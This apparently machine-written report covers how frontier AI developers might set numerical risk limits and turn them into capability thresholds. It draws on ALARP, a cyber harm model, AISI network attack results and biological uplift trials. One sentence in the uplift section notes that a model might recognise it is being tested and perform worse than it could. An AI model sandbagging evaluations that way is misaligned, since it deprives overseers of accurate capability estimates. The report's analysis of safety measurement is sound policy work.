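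Under ALARP, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A measure is therefore still compulsory if its burden slightly outweighs its benefit. Neither the courts nor the regulators have defined "gross". UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, notes that HSE suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. ONR starts from evidence from the Sizewell B inquiry, which suggested a factor of 10 for high risks.

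Suppose a developer sets an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the risk of an event that kills 1,000 people, and a lower limit of 1 in a million. It estimates its current risk at 1 in 20,000, which is between the limits, and a new monitoring system would halve it. That would prevent 0.025 expected deaths a year, a benefit of $250,000 if the developer values preventing a death at $10 million. If its rule is to spend up to 10 times the benefit, it should install the system unless it costs more than $2.5 million a year.

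The answer is only as reliable as the risk estimate. If the true risk were ten times higher, the system would be worth up to $25 million a year, and the company would already be above its upper limit. ONR reduces its dependence on such calculations by starting with "relevant good practice", the standards it already recognises as satisfying the law. An operator then has to consider whether it can reasonably do more. Frontier AI has fewer settled standards, so a developer would need to rely more on the uncertain calculation. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues also call ALARP vague and say it can lead to excessive caution and less innovation.

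Despite these weaknesses, the two-limit scheme suits a developer better than a single limit. With only one limit, a company just below it has no reason to adopt even a cheap improvement. But the two-limit scheme works badly if the company treats the lower limit as permission to stop. In British law, the duty to reduce risk applies at every level of risk, and inspectors use the lower limit only to decide where to spend their time. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps the numbers but renames the lower limit the "regulatory focus level". It warns that these levels are not targets or objectives.

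### What the limit covers

Two companies can promise to keep a risk below 1 in a million and mean different things. The meaning depends on which harms count, what period and area the limit covers, what it means for a model to cause a harm, and whether the company counts all the risk or only the risk its model adds.

A limit for 1,000-death events doesn't cover an attack that kills 200 people, although the state laws in California, New York and Illinois would treat that attack as a catastrophe if it met their other conditions. A company could therefore set limits at several levels of severity. If it kept expected deaths the same at each level, a limit of 1 in a million for 1,000 deaths would correspond to 1 in 50,000 for 50 deaths. A company that considered large disasters especially bad would lower the limit faster than the death toll rises.

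The limit also depends on how many kinds of risk it combines. The FAA used to set separate limits for debris, toxic release and distant blast effects from launches. Each hazard could contribute up to 30 expected casualties per million launches, for a total of 90. The new rule sets a single combined limit of 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches, or 100 per million. Because the FAA requires only one significant figure, a result as high as 149 per million rounds down to the limit, so the highest permitted total rose by about two-thirds. Combining the hazards also lets an operator accept more risk from one if the others pose less. A launch with 80 expected casualties per million from debris and none from the other hazards would have failed under the old rule but passes under the new one.

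A combined limit lets a developer reduce risk where it is cheapest, but it could also hide a large biological risk if the cyber and loss-of-control risks are small. Adding a ceiling for each kind of risk would avoid this. The developer should also specify how it rounds its figures.

A risk limit also depends on whose deaths it counts. Before the 2016 change, the launch rule excluded people on ships from the collective limit and separately controlled the chance of debris hitting a ship (FAA, *Waivers of Ship Protection Probability of Impact Requirement*, 2016). An AI company might similarly count only deaths among its users or in countries where it sells its products, but neither approach would make sense for a pathogen, which could kill people outside both groups.

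Aviation measures risk per flight-hour, spaceflight per launch, and nuclear power per year. A limit for each use of an AI model can look strict while permitting a great deal of harm. If a service had a billion conversations a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one every day. A yearly limit for the whole company avoids this problem, but it could miss harm that occurs after the year in which the model helped. Koessler and colleagues note that someone may need several years to build a biological weapon. The company could instead limit the chance that a year's releases will ever lead to a catastrophe. This matters especially for downloadable weights, which the company can't recall.

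American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the wider population within 50 miles. A frontier AI developer should usually count harm anywhere in the world, since people can use its models far from where it operates.

Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's action. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a harm must at least pass this test to count toward a risk limit, and that the limit might cover only direct effects. Such a limit would include an attack that a model helped with, but exclude harm to workers who lost their jobs because of AI.

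The but-for test can fail when several models are equally capable. If an attacker could have used either of two models, neither is necessary, and each developer could blame the other. A safer rule is to count the harm if the model contributed substantially, even if another model could have done the same.

**Total or marginal risk.** For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit marginal risk (the risk AI adds), expressed as an absolute amount. They point out that percentages can mislead, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more extra deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. For a new danger, such as a model escaping human control, the total and marginal risks are the same.

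Choosing the baseline is the hard part. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 in a million without AI and 5 in a million if either or both of two equally capable models are available. If each developer includes the other's model in its baseline, each can say that it adds no risk, although together they have added 4 in a million. Comparing each model with its predecessor has a similar flaw. Ten releases could each add a seemingly negligible 1 in 10 million, but together they would add 1 in a million.

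A fixed baseline without frontier AI prevents both problems. It also matches the US state laws, which do not let developers discount information merely because another foundation model provides it. A developer could reasonably argue for an exception in a particular case if people can already download an equally dangerous model, since withholding its own would then achieve little. But it should state the exception openly and keep the baseline fixed. A baseline that included models rivals are only expected to release would be worse than one that included existing models. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly because it expected the others to do so. The same concern applies to clauses that relax safeguards when rivals relax theirs.

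### Splitting a limit among developers

Society is concerned with the total risk from all developers, but each developer controls only its own part. Suppose, for illustration, that society tolerated a 1 in a million chance per year of AI causing an event that killed 1,000 people. If this limit were split equally among five developers and three kinds of risk, each developer would be allowed a chance of about 6.7 in 100 million per year for each kind. There is a precedent in aviation, which divides its overall safety target among 100 failure conditions.

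Even if the risks are connected, the chance that at least one of 15 events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. But that sum stays within the limit only if every developer complies. If four developers met their shares and the fifth had a risk of 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 100 times the limit, and the other four couldn't make up for it by reducing their own risks further.

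An equal split is simple, but it isn't obviously fair, because a developer with a billion users would get the same share as one with a few thousand. Dividing the limit in proportion to usage would make sense for accidents that become more likely as more people use a model. It makes less sense for terrorism, because one determined group can cause the harm and will probably choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. For misuse, an equal split therefore seems better, even though it holds a small company to the same limit as a large one. There is also no particular reason to give the three kinds of risk equal shares. If halving cyber risk costs far more than halving biological risk, a sensible split would allow more cyber risk and less biological risk.

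When a sixth developer enters, the equal share for each kind of risk falls to about 5.6 in 100 million. The existing developers must each reduce their risk by a sixth, or the total will rise to 1.2 in a million. They may object to having their shares cut to make room for a competitor. Giving the newcomer only what is left of the limit would be worse, since the first five have already used all of it.

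One solution is to keep some shares in reserve. If the original five had planned for eight developers, each would have started with about 4.2 in 100 million for each kind of risk, leaving room for three more companies. A regulator would be the natural body to hold the reserve. Without a regulator, a developer can still set its own limit by assuming that it will have more competitors than it does now.

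These small numbers can give a false impression of precision. Nobody can currently tell whether a model's yearly risk is 4.2 or 6.7 in 100 million. The calculation is more useful for catching large mistakes, such as a company setting its own limit at the total risk society would tolerate from all developers combined.

### Proposals for AI and who should decide

Several researchers have proposed ways to set limits for AI but left most of the numbers open. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers state a "risk tolerance" as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, developers could instead state a probability for a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

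The 10% figure is only an example, and a company should not adopt it without thinking through what it permits. A 10% chance every year would mean a 65% chance of at least one such event within ten years. The scenario also covers both a brief local power cut, for which a lenient limit might be reasonable, and the collapse of a national grid, for which it hardly would be.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) consider a broader range of harms in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. Their list includes large-scale discrimination, misinformation and economic disruption alongside weapons and cyberattacks. They recommend leaving a safety margin, comparing models with suitable base cases to distinguish "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk, and aiming for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". They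 deliberately draw no explicit red lines. This list is useful because deaths are not the only serious harm. But discrimination and a chemical attack would be hard to put on the same numerical scale, so a developer would probably do better to set separate criteria for them.

The proposals mostly agree on who should decide how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate choice. Campos and colleagues also want regulators to decide, through democratic processes, while Raman and colleagues favour deliberation among many groups. The main argument is that the people who bear the risk should have a say in how large it is. A company earns money from a release while other people bear much of the risk, so it has a reason to choose a lenient limit.

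Democratic decisions don't automatically produce a consistent limit, as the difference between the British and Swiss figures suggests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) identifies unsolved problems in both setting risk criteria and deciding when a risk is acceptable. But a developer that waits for society to decide still chooses to accept the risk that remains after safeguards whenever it releases a model, and outsiders usually cannot tell how large that risk is.

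Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to write down their risk tolerance, consult the public, and justify any large departure from other industries' norms, for example with a cost-benefit analysis. This seems the best compromise available. A developer should describe its tolerance as provisional and explain whose views it considered, since consulting only its own customers would leave out many of the people at risk.

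### Whether unreliable estimates can support a limit

The most serious objection to a risk limit is that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. There are few past incidents to base estimates on, and the relevant information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Raman and colleagues doubt that estimates for rare disasters can provide a clear cutoff and expect them to yield "a very broad plausible range".

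Koessler and colleagues accept most of this objection. They answer that risk limits should inform decisions, including where to set capability thresholds, but not determine them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, possibly with veto power, or run further tests.

They also argue that even an imperfect limit is useful. A company that chooses its limit before seeing the results will find it harder to persuade itself afterwards that the risk is acceptable. Measuring biological and cyber risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also helps the company compare them and avoid spending heavily on the smaller one.

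Nuclear regulation partly supports their answer. Most of ONR's numerical limits are guidance for inspectors rather than legal requirements, even though nuclear engineers have much better data than AI developers. But an operator that exceeds an upper limit must show that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term, and must have a plan to reduce it later. Otherwise ONR will consider shutting the facility down or restricting its work.

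Koessler and colleagues' proposal needs a similar consequence for crossing the limit. They would allow a company to keep a capability threshold that appears too risky if the company has good reasons to distrust the risk estimate. That is sensible in principle, but a company could distrust only the estimates it dislikes. "Inform" should therefore mean that crossing the limit shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to proceed. They should have to explain in writing why the estimate is wrong or why the release is justified, and someone outside the product team should decide whether they are right.

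A limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the path to harm into steps and asking a different assessor about each one. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with planning and another how much it helps with obtaining materials. This makes it harder for any one assessor to aim for a particular total, though the company could still choose assessors who tend to give low figures. Outside reviewers should therefore help choose the assessors.

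The company must also decide which figure from an uncertain estimate to compare with the limit. Suppose its experts think the yearly risk lies somewhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, with each tenfold band equally likely. The middle estimate is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 9,000 because the highest band contributes most of the risk. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, the middle estimate just meets it, while the average is about eleven times too high.

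The average is the better figure for a limit on expected harm because it weights the worst possibilities by their probability. Adding a pessimistic assumption at every step would overstate the risk. Doubling the estimate at each of five steps would multiply the final result by 32, and the company might no longer be able to tell which safeguards mattered. In its 2026 draft, ONR asks for best estimates where practicable, partly because its framework is based on actual industrial data. In the example, the company should treat the limit as exceeded until it has evidence that rules out the higher estimates.

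## Turning a risk limit into a capability test

A developer needs a risk model to turn its risk limit into a test that an AI model can pass or fail. A risk model sets out the steps by which the AI model's abilities could lead to harm and gives a probability for each step. Only a few publications provide a foundation for building risk models for AI, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop. One of them, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), divides the process of building a risk model into six steps.

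### The six steps

1. Choose the scenarios. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The categories that Murray and colleagues use for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, far too many to model. They keep a few that are realistic, mostly familiar from past incidents, and likely to change if attackers use AI.

2. Build a risk model for each scenario. For deliberate misuse, it has four parts: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. Attackers and attempts are separate because AI may tempt new people into crime and may also let existing criminals work faster.

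3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the risk without AI, from past incidents and statistics. Experts then review the figures. As a check on one reviewer, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one person.

4. Choose a key risk indicator, such as a test score, for each part of the model. The test should be relevant to that part, accepted by other researchers, and unsaturated, which means that the best models still score well below the maximum.

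5. Estimate the uplift. Experts consider a test task and suppose that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. They then estimate the probability that an attacker with this model would complete a given step. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that links test results to probabilities.

6. Combine the estimates. A computer simulation repeatedly draws a value for every part of the model and calculates the yearly harm. Each draw uses one expert's answers throughout, so that it reflects a consistent set of beliefs. The result is a range of possible harm, whose average the developer can compare with its limit.

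The developer also has to decide how finely to divide an attack into steps. Narrow steps are easier to match to a test. But if experts imagine different kinds of attack, their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen.

### How the numbers combine

The added harm from AI is the harm with AI minus the baseline, summed over all the pathways (the separate kinds of attack):

Added harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × H₁ − N₀ × P₀ × H₀)

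N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that each succeeds, and H is the harm per success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success causes $1 million in harm. Without AI, the annual harm is $100 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 15%, the harm rises by $80 million to $180 million. More attempts alone would have added $20 million, and a higher success rate alone would have added $50 million. The remaining $10 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

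The probability P usually covers several steps. If the attacker must complete all of them, P is the product of each step's probability of success, given success at the earlier steps. Three steps with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50% give an overall chance of 10%. A model that raises the middle probability from 40% to 80% doubles the overall chance. If a step already succeeds 90% of the time, even perfect help would raise the overall chance by only a ninth. For this reason, Murray and colleagues don't ask their cyber experts about uplift to steps that succeed more than 85% of the time without AI.

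If an attacker can try several independent routes, the chance that at least one works is one minus the product of their failure rates. For two routes with success rates of 30% and 20%, that is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. Multiplying the success rates would give 6%, the chance that both work. If the attacker can try only one route, perhaps because a failure would alert the target, the chance of success is that route's success rate.

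The chance that at least one route succeeds is easy to miscalculate when routes share a step. Suppose two routes begin with the same step, which succeeds half the time, and each then has an independent 40% chance of working. Each route has a 20% chance overall. Treating the routes as independent would give a 36% chance that at least one works, but the correct figure is 32%, because both fail whenever the shared step fails.

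Murray and colleagues make several simplifications that probably lead to low estimates. They assume that the number of attackers doesn't rise when an attack becomes easier, and they leave out routes that nobody has thought of. Their ranges also describe uncertainty about the average outcome, not the full spread of outcomes, so they recommend modelling extreme events separately. A developer whose limit concerns events that kill 1,000 people would need to follow that advice, because the basic method handles such events worst.

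### What happened when experts supplied the numbers

The fifth step depends on expert judgement because there are few records of AI-assisted attacks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear plants (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025).

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried the method on nine cyber scenarios. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine accepted and worked on one of the scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each of about 50 questions, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed and revised their answers. Murray and Barrett estimate in their methodology paper that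 a single risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

The experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no ceiling. The disagreement still makes it harder to set thresholds, which usually concern abilities that models don't have yet. Some answers also suggested fatigue or misunderstanding. One expert's estimate of a risk with AI was only a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

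The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts for the other eight scenarios. On the scenario that the human experts had also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. In the simulated estimates, the AI of late 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It seemed to reduce risk in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had.

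Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the gap between human and simulated experts is a good reason to follow that advice. A developer might reasonably use simulated experts to find which steps deserve attention, then pay human experts to estimate those steps.

Indicators can also become outdated before a company finishes using them. One of the study's two tests was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 60%. By July 2026, the best score had reached about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the test as saturated.

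### From the estimates to a threshold

Once a developer has a curve linking test results to harm, it can read off the threshold. Suppose it will accept $100 million a year of added harm from cyberattacks and believes one scenario accounts for a fifth of the total, which makes that scenario's limit $20 million a year. Experts estimate the added harm from that scenario at $6 million a year if the hardest task a model can solve is task 2, $15 million if it is task 3, and $60 million if it is task 4. A model that solves task 4 is over the limit. With a safety margin of one task, the developer would act when a model solves task 3.

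The same figures show how effective the safeguards must be. At task 4, they would have to cut the harm by two-thirds, from $60 million to $20 million, and the developer would then have to measure whether they did. Murray and colleagues propose this sequence for setting thresholds in general. It gives the developer a capability threshold and a safeguard threshold, both derived from the same limit.

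The scenario's share of the total is the least certain figure in this example. If the scenario really made up a twentieth of cyber risk, a developer that held it to $20 million could be allowing $400 million overall. A developer should therefore explain how it chose both the share and the estimates for the scenario.

### A cyber calculation from July 2026

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Their baseline for worldwide cybercrime without AI is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Another team produced this estimate by combining a British business survey, an American survey of individuals, and global spending on cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound, because many losses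 go unreported.

They divide the $500 billion among ten pathways, arranged in five tiers from unskilled criminals to states. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which comes to $100 billion. They then assume that public access to the model adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Across all ten pathways, the added harm totals $67.9 billion a year.

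Most of the inputs are guesses. The $500 billion comes from outside data and the 60% from a test described below, but Anterola and colleagues chose the other figures themselves, including the number of extra attempts, and adjusted the pathways so that they added up to the baseline. They also skipped the simulation in the sixth step, so their $67.9 billion is a single estimate without a range.

The calculation is also narrower than the formula, because it includes the attempts that AI adds but not any improvement in the attempts criminals would have made anyway. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, the added harm on that pathway would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Making the same change on all six pathways in the lowest three tiers would raise the total to about $164 billion. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes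 every existing attacker uses the model and benefits equally, but it shows that the result depends heavily on whether improvements to existing attempts are included.

Multiplying the experts' probabilities for the separate steps of a ransomware attack gives a success rate of 8.4%, about a seventh of the test's 60%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it. Both figures could be reasonable, because the experts were considering a somewhat different attack and the test has no defenders. Using 8.4% for the two pathways that rely on the test would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

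The $67.9 billion total also leaves out any benefit to defenders, who can use AI to find weaknesses and detect attacks. About 73% of the total comes from the two lowest tiers, which mostly involve common crimes such as phishing. Anterola and colleagues believe that defensive AI is most mature there, but they have no measurements to support this. If it prevented half of the added harm in those tiers, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of it, $18.25 billion would remain, or about $3.7 billion using the lowest baseline of $100 billion. Their conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion in harm a year is therefore much more robust than any particular figure in the calculation.

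The $67.9 billion baseline is a yearly total, but the $1 billion reference comes from the state laws, which count only damage from a single incident. Most of the baseline comes from the two lowest tiers, where the average success costs between $10,000 and $550,000. The baseline also includes spending on security, which is not property damage.

A developer comparing its model with the legal definition would have to estimate how often AI adds an incident costing more than $1 billion. Only two of the ten pathways have an average harm that large. On the paper's assumptions, AI would add about 0.0026 successful attacks a year on these two pathways, or roughly one every 380 years. Some attacks on the other pathways could also cost more than $1 billion, even though their average is lower, so the true figure might be higher. Still, added billion-dollar incidents look rare under the same assumptions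 that put the yearly total at 68 times the reference. A company should decide whether it wants to limit the yearly total or the frequency of billion-dollar incidents before it chooses a number.

### Making the release condition part of the threshold

The $67.9 billion estimate assumes that anyone can use the model through a public service. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5%, of what it would be under public release. That share would be about 7.4% if the baseline cost of cybercrime were $100 billion a year and about 0.7% if it were $1 trillion.

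Anterola and colleagues estimate the added harm under five release conditions:

| Release condition | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
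| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The differences between the rows are guesses too. Anterola and colleagues assume vetting cuts the exposure to the least skilled attackers to 0.1% of the public level, but only to 9% for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. If the true figures for vetted access were a little more than three times theirs, the central estimate would exceed $1 billion. They recommend treating the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, since nobody has shown that an existing vetting scheme achieves it.

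An auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept a malicious customer, how often monitoring misses misuse, and how easily people can steal accounts or the model's weights. Multiplying the failure rates of identity checks and monitoring can understate the exposure, because applicants who can fool an identity check may also be better at avoiding detection. Suppose identity checks admit 5% of malicious applicants and monitoring misses 20% of misuse. Multiplying the two gives 1%, which meets the target. If monitoring misses 60% of misuse by the malicious applicants who were admitted, the exposure is 3%, twice the target.

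Because the harm depends heavily on access, a threshold should state an action for each release condition. For example, a developer could allow public access until a model completes a certain test, then restrict it to vetted customers until audits show that the safeguards work. The threshold for downloadable weights should be lower than for public access, since the developer can't recall the weights or keep its safeguards in place.

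### The 32-step network test

Anterola and colleagues base their main cyber indicator on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The network has about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would take roughly 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. Testers give the model up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes.

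| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7, with 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15, with only 5 attempts at the full budget |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later result | Not given | 3 of 10 |
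| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |

AISI reported that the earlier version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the first GPT-5.5 result, and AISI gives the two later ones. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three completions to six on the company network could be partly luck, but the Cooling Tower result suggests that the model had improved. A developer should therefore repeat the test on later versions of a model, even if they keep the same name.

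Anterola and colleagues propose that any full completion within 100 million tokens should trigger stronger safeguards, provided the developer fixes the number of attempts and the testing software beforehand. They prefer this to a rule such as "more than 5% of attempts" because a company would have to justify choosing 5%, while the change from never finishing to sometimes finishing is easier to recognise. In their data, no model released before 2026 finished.

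The trigger doesn't follow from the $1 billion reference. On the paper's figures, a model that never completed the test would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm under public access, because most of the harm comes from simpler crimes. Keeping a model below the trigger would not keep it below the limit. Anterola and colleagues say that their trigger doesn't depend on the dollar calculation. It is best understood as a warning about sophisticated attacks, and a company worried about total harm would also need indicators for fraud and other common crimes. The 2025 study found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information.

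The threshold also needs to specify a computing budget. Performance on the test rose by up to 59% when testers increased the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt at 100 million might succeed at 500 million, and a wealthy attacker could pay for that. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the test's 32 steps into nine milestones. A developer could use these to see whether a model that never finishes is getting closer as the budget grows.

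In other respects, the test is easier than a real attack. The attacker starts inside the network, and there are no active defenders, defensive software or penalties for setting off alarms. Completing the test therefore doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. Outside researchers had not replicated the results by July 2026, so the test only partly meets the requirement that other researchers accept it.

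The trigger is less useful to developers whose models have already crossed it. The EU Code requires at least one risk tier above a model's current level, so a company whose model has completed the network also needs a harder test. Anterola and colleagues suggest further levels for finding vulnerabilities without human help and for attacking well-defended targets. One possible indicator is CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks built from real software flaws. The best published success rate on it in their review was about 20%.

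### Why there is no number for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons and concluded that they couldn't justify a number. For cyberattacks, incident records give at least a rough idea of how many occur, how often they succeed and how much they cost. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for researchers to observe any of these. Experts can estimate the probabilities, but nobody can check their estimates against past attacks.

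There is also no suitable test. The review contained none that could still distinguish between models, had been validated by several parties and represented the whole process. Several organisations use the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge. The best models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts, so it can still distinguish between models, but it covers only one part of the process. Models have already reached the top of some tests of general knowledge about biological threats. Anthropic's uplift trials, in which people work with or without a model, come closer to covering the whole process, but outsiders can't repeat them and other companies don't use the same design.

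Uplift trials have produced mixed results. A 2024 trial by RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and plans written using only the internet. Anthropic later reported an uplift of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Claude Opus 4.5, just below the warning level of 2 it had set in advance. But Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and made more critical errors. In April's trial of Mythos Preview, no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

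These results don't show a steady rise, but they aren't strong evidence that the risk has stopped growing. The Anthropic trials were small, and the company published the figures without confidence intervals, so the differences between 1.82, 1.97 and the later result may be due to chance. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and perform worse than it could.

Anterola and colleagues describe what a future threshold should look like rather than giving a number. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the simulated results exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, such as a doubling of the chance of success. This rule is cautious because a one-in-ten chance that the model more than doubled the attacker's chances would be enough to meet it. The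 uplift would also have to be concentrated in the stages that currently hold attackers back, where the obstacles are mainly physical access or practical skill.

The last condition is debatable. Anterola and colleagues argue that better information makes little difference while the practical stages remain so difficult. But the chances of completing each stage multiply, so help with an early stage raises the overall chance by the same proportion however hard the later stages are. Suppose an attacker has a 25% chance of completing the planning and a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing everything after it. Help that made the planning certain to succeed would raise the overall chance from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the developer's limit were 1 in 20,000 per attempt, the model would exceed it without helping at any practical stage.

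The argument works better if attackers could already plan well without AI. If they already had a 90% chance of succeeding at planning, perfect help would raise their overall chance of success by only a ninth. The condition therefore depends on this baseline, which nobody has yet estimated in a standard way. A developer should review the condition regularly because the practical obstacles may weaken as laboratories automate more of their work, and because treating a stage as a single obstacle understates the risk if attackers have several ways around it. The proposed threshold could also miss smaller attacks that the state laws would still treat as catastrophes, since its scenarios involve mass deaths.

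*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) acknowledges that precise estimates are not always feasible or appropriate, and describes attaching numbers to broad qualitative levels as one alternative. A developer could ask whether a model multiplies the chance of success by a factor of less than two, two to ten, or more than ten, and set out in advance how it would respond to each answer.

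Until better tests exist, the developer will often be unable to tell which of these bands a model belongs in. It should then apply the safeguards for the highest band it can't rule out. This may restrict some safe models, but the cost gives the company a reason to pay for better evidence. Automated AI research is even harder to connect to a particular harm, and Anterola and colleagues base their threshold for it on the speed of AI progress instead.

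## Comparing a target with what other developers do

A developer that has derived a threshold from its own risk limit still doesn't know whether other companies would consider it strict, ordinary or lax. Comparing it with their thresholds can reveal a mistake in the calculation and can show which stricter measures are practical, because another company has already adopted them. The comparison matters most for a target, meaning a threshold a company adopts beyond what the law requires, because the law sets no standard to judge it against.

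The comparison has five steps:

1. Choose the peer group.
2. Collect the safety frameworks in force, and evidence of how each company applies its own.
3. Translate their wording into a common unit.
4. Place the target in the resulting range.
5. Justify the place in writing.

### Choosing peers and collecting their documents

A developer should compare its target with those of companies whose models could cause similar harm, whatever the companies' size or nationality. At the frontier, that probably means fewer than a dozen companies. The developer should choose them before it looks at their thresholds. Otherwise it could pick whichever group makes its own target look strict.

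A comparison needs to cover more than one document per company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement. The company has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice: weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Someone who read only the older framework would wrongly conclude that OpenAI has no tier for manipulation. When it announced the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the older one remains the foundation and includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers only part of what the company publishes. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves the definitions in laws such as California's to separate compliance documents.

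The developer should record the version and date of everything it collects. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and then revised it four times by 8 July. Three of those revisions changed the wording of a capability threshold. When Anterola and colleagues published their comparison of frameworks on 20 July, the Anthropic text they had translated was already two versions out of date.

Company announcements are also worth collecting. In November 2026, OpenAI said it trains frontier models without live internet access and was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Other developers can also train without live internet access, whether or not the practice appears in a framework.

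### Which frameworks contain numbers

Few of the largest developers attach numbers to their capability thresholds, and those that do use them mainly for automated AI research.

| Developer and version | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | In words | No threshold | Progress at twice the earlier rate, or models that can replace all its researchers at a cost within a factor of five |
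| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | In words, two levels | In words, two levels | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | In words | In words | In words: progress "substantially accelerating" |

OpenAI's version is the one that Constantin reported in August 2026 the company was rewriting.

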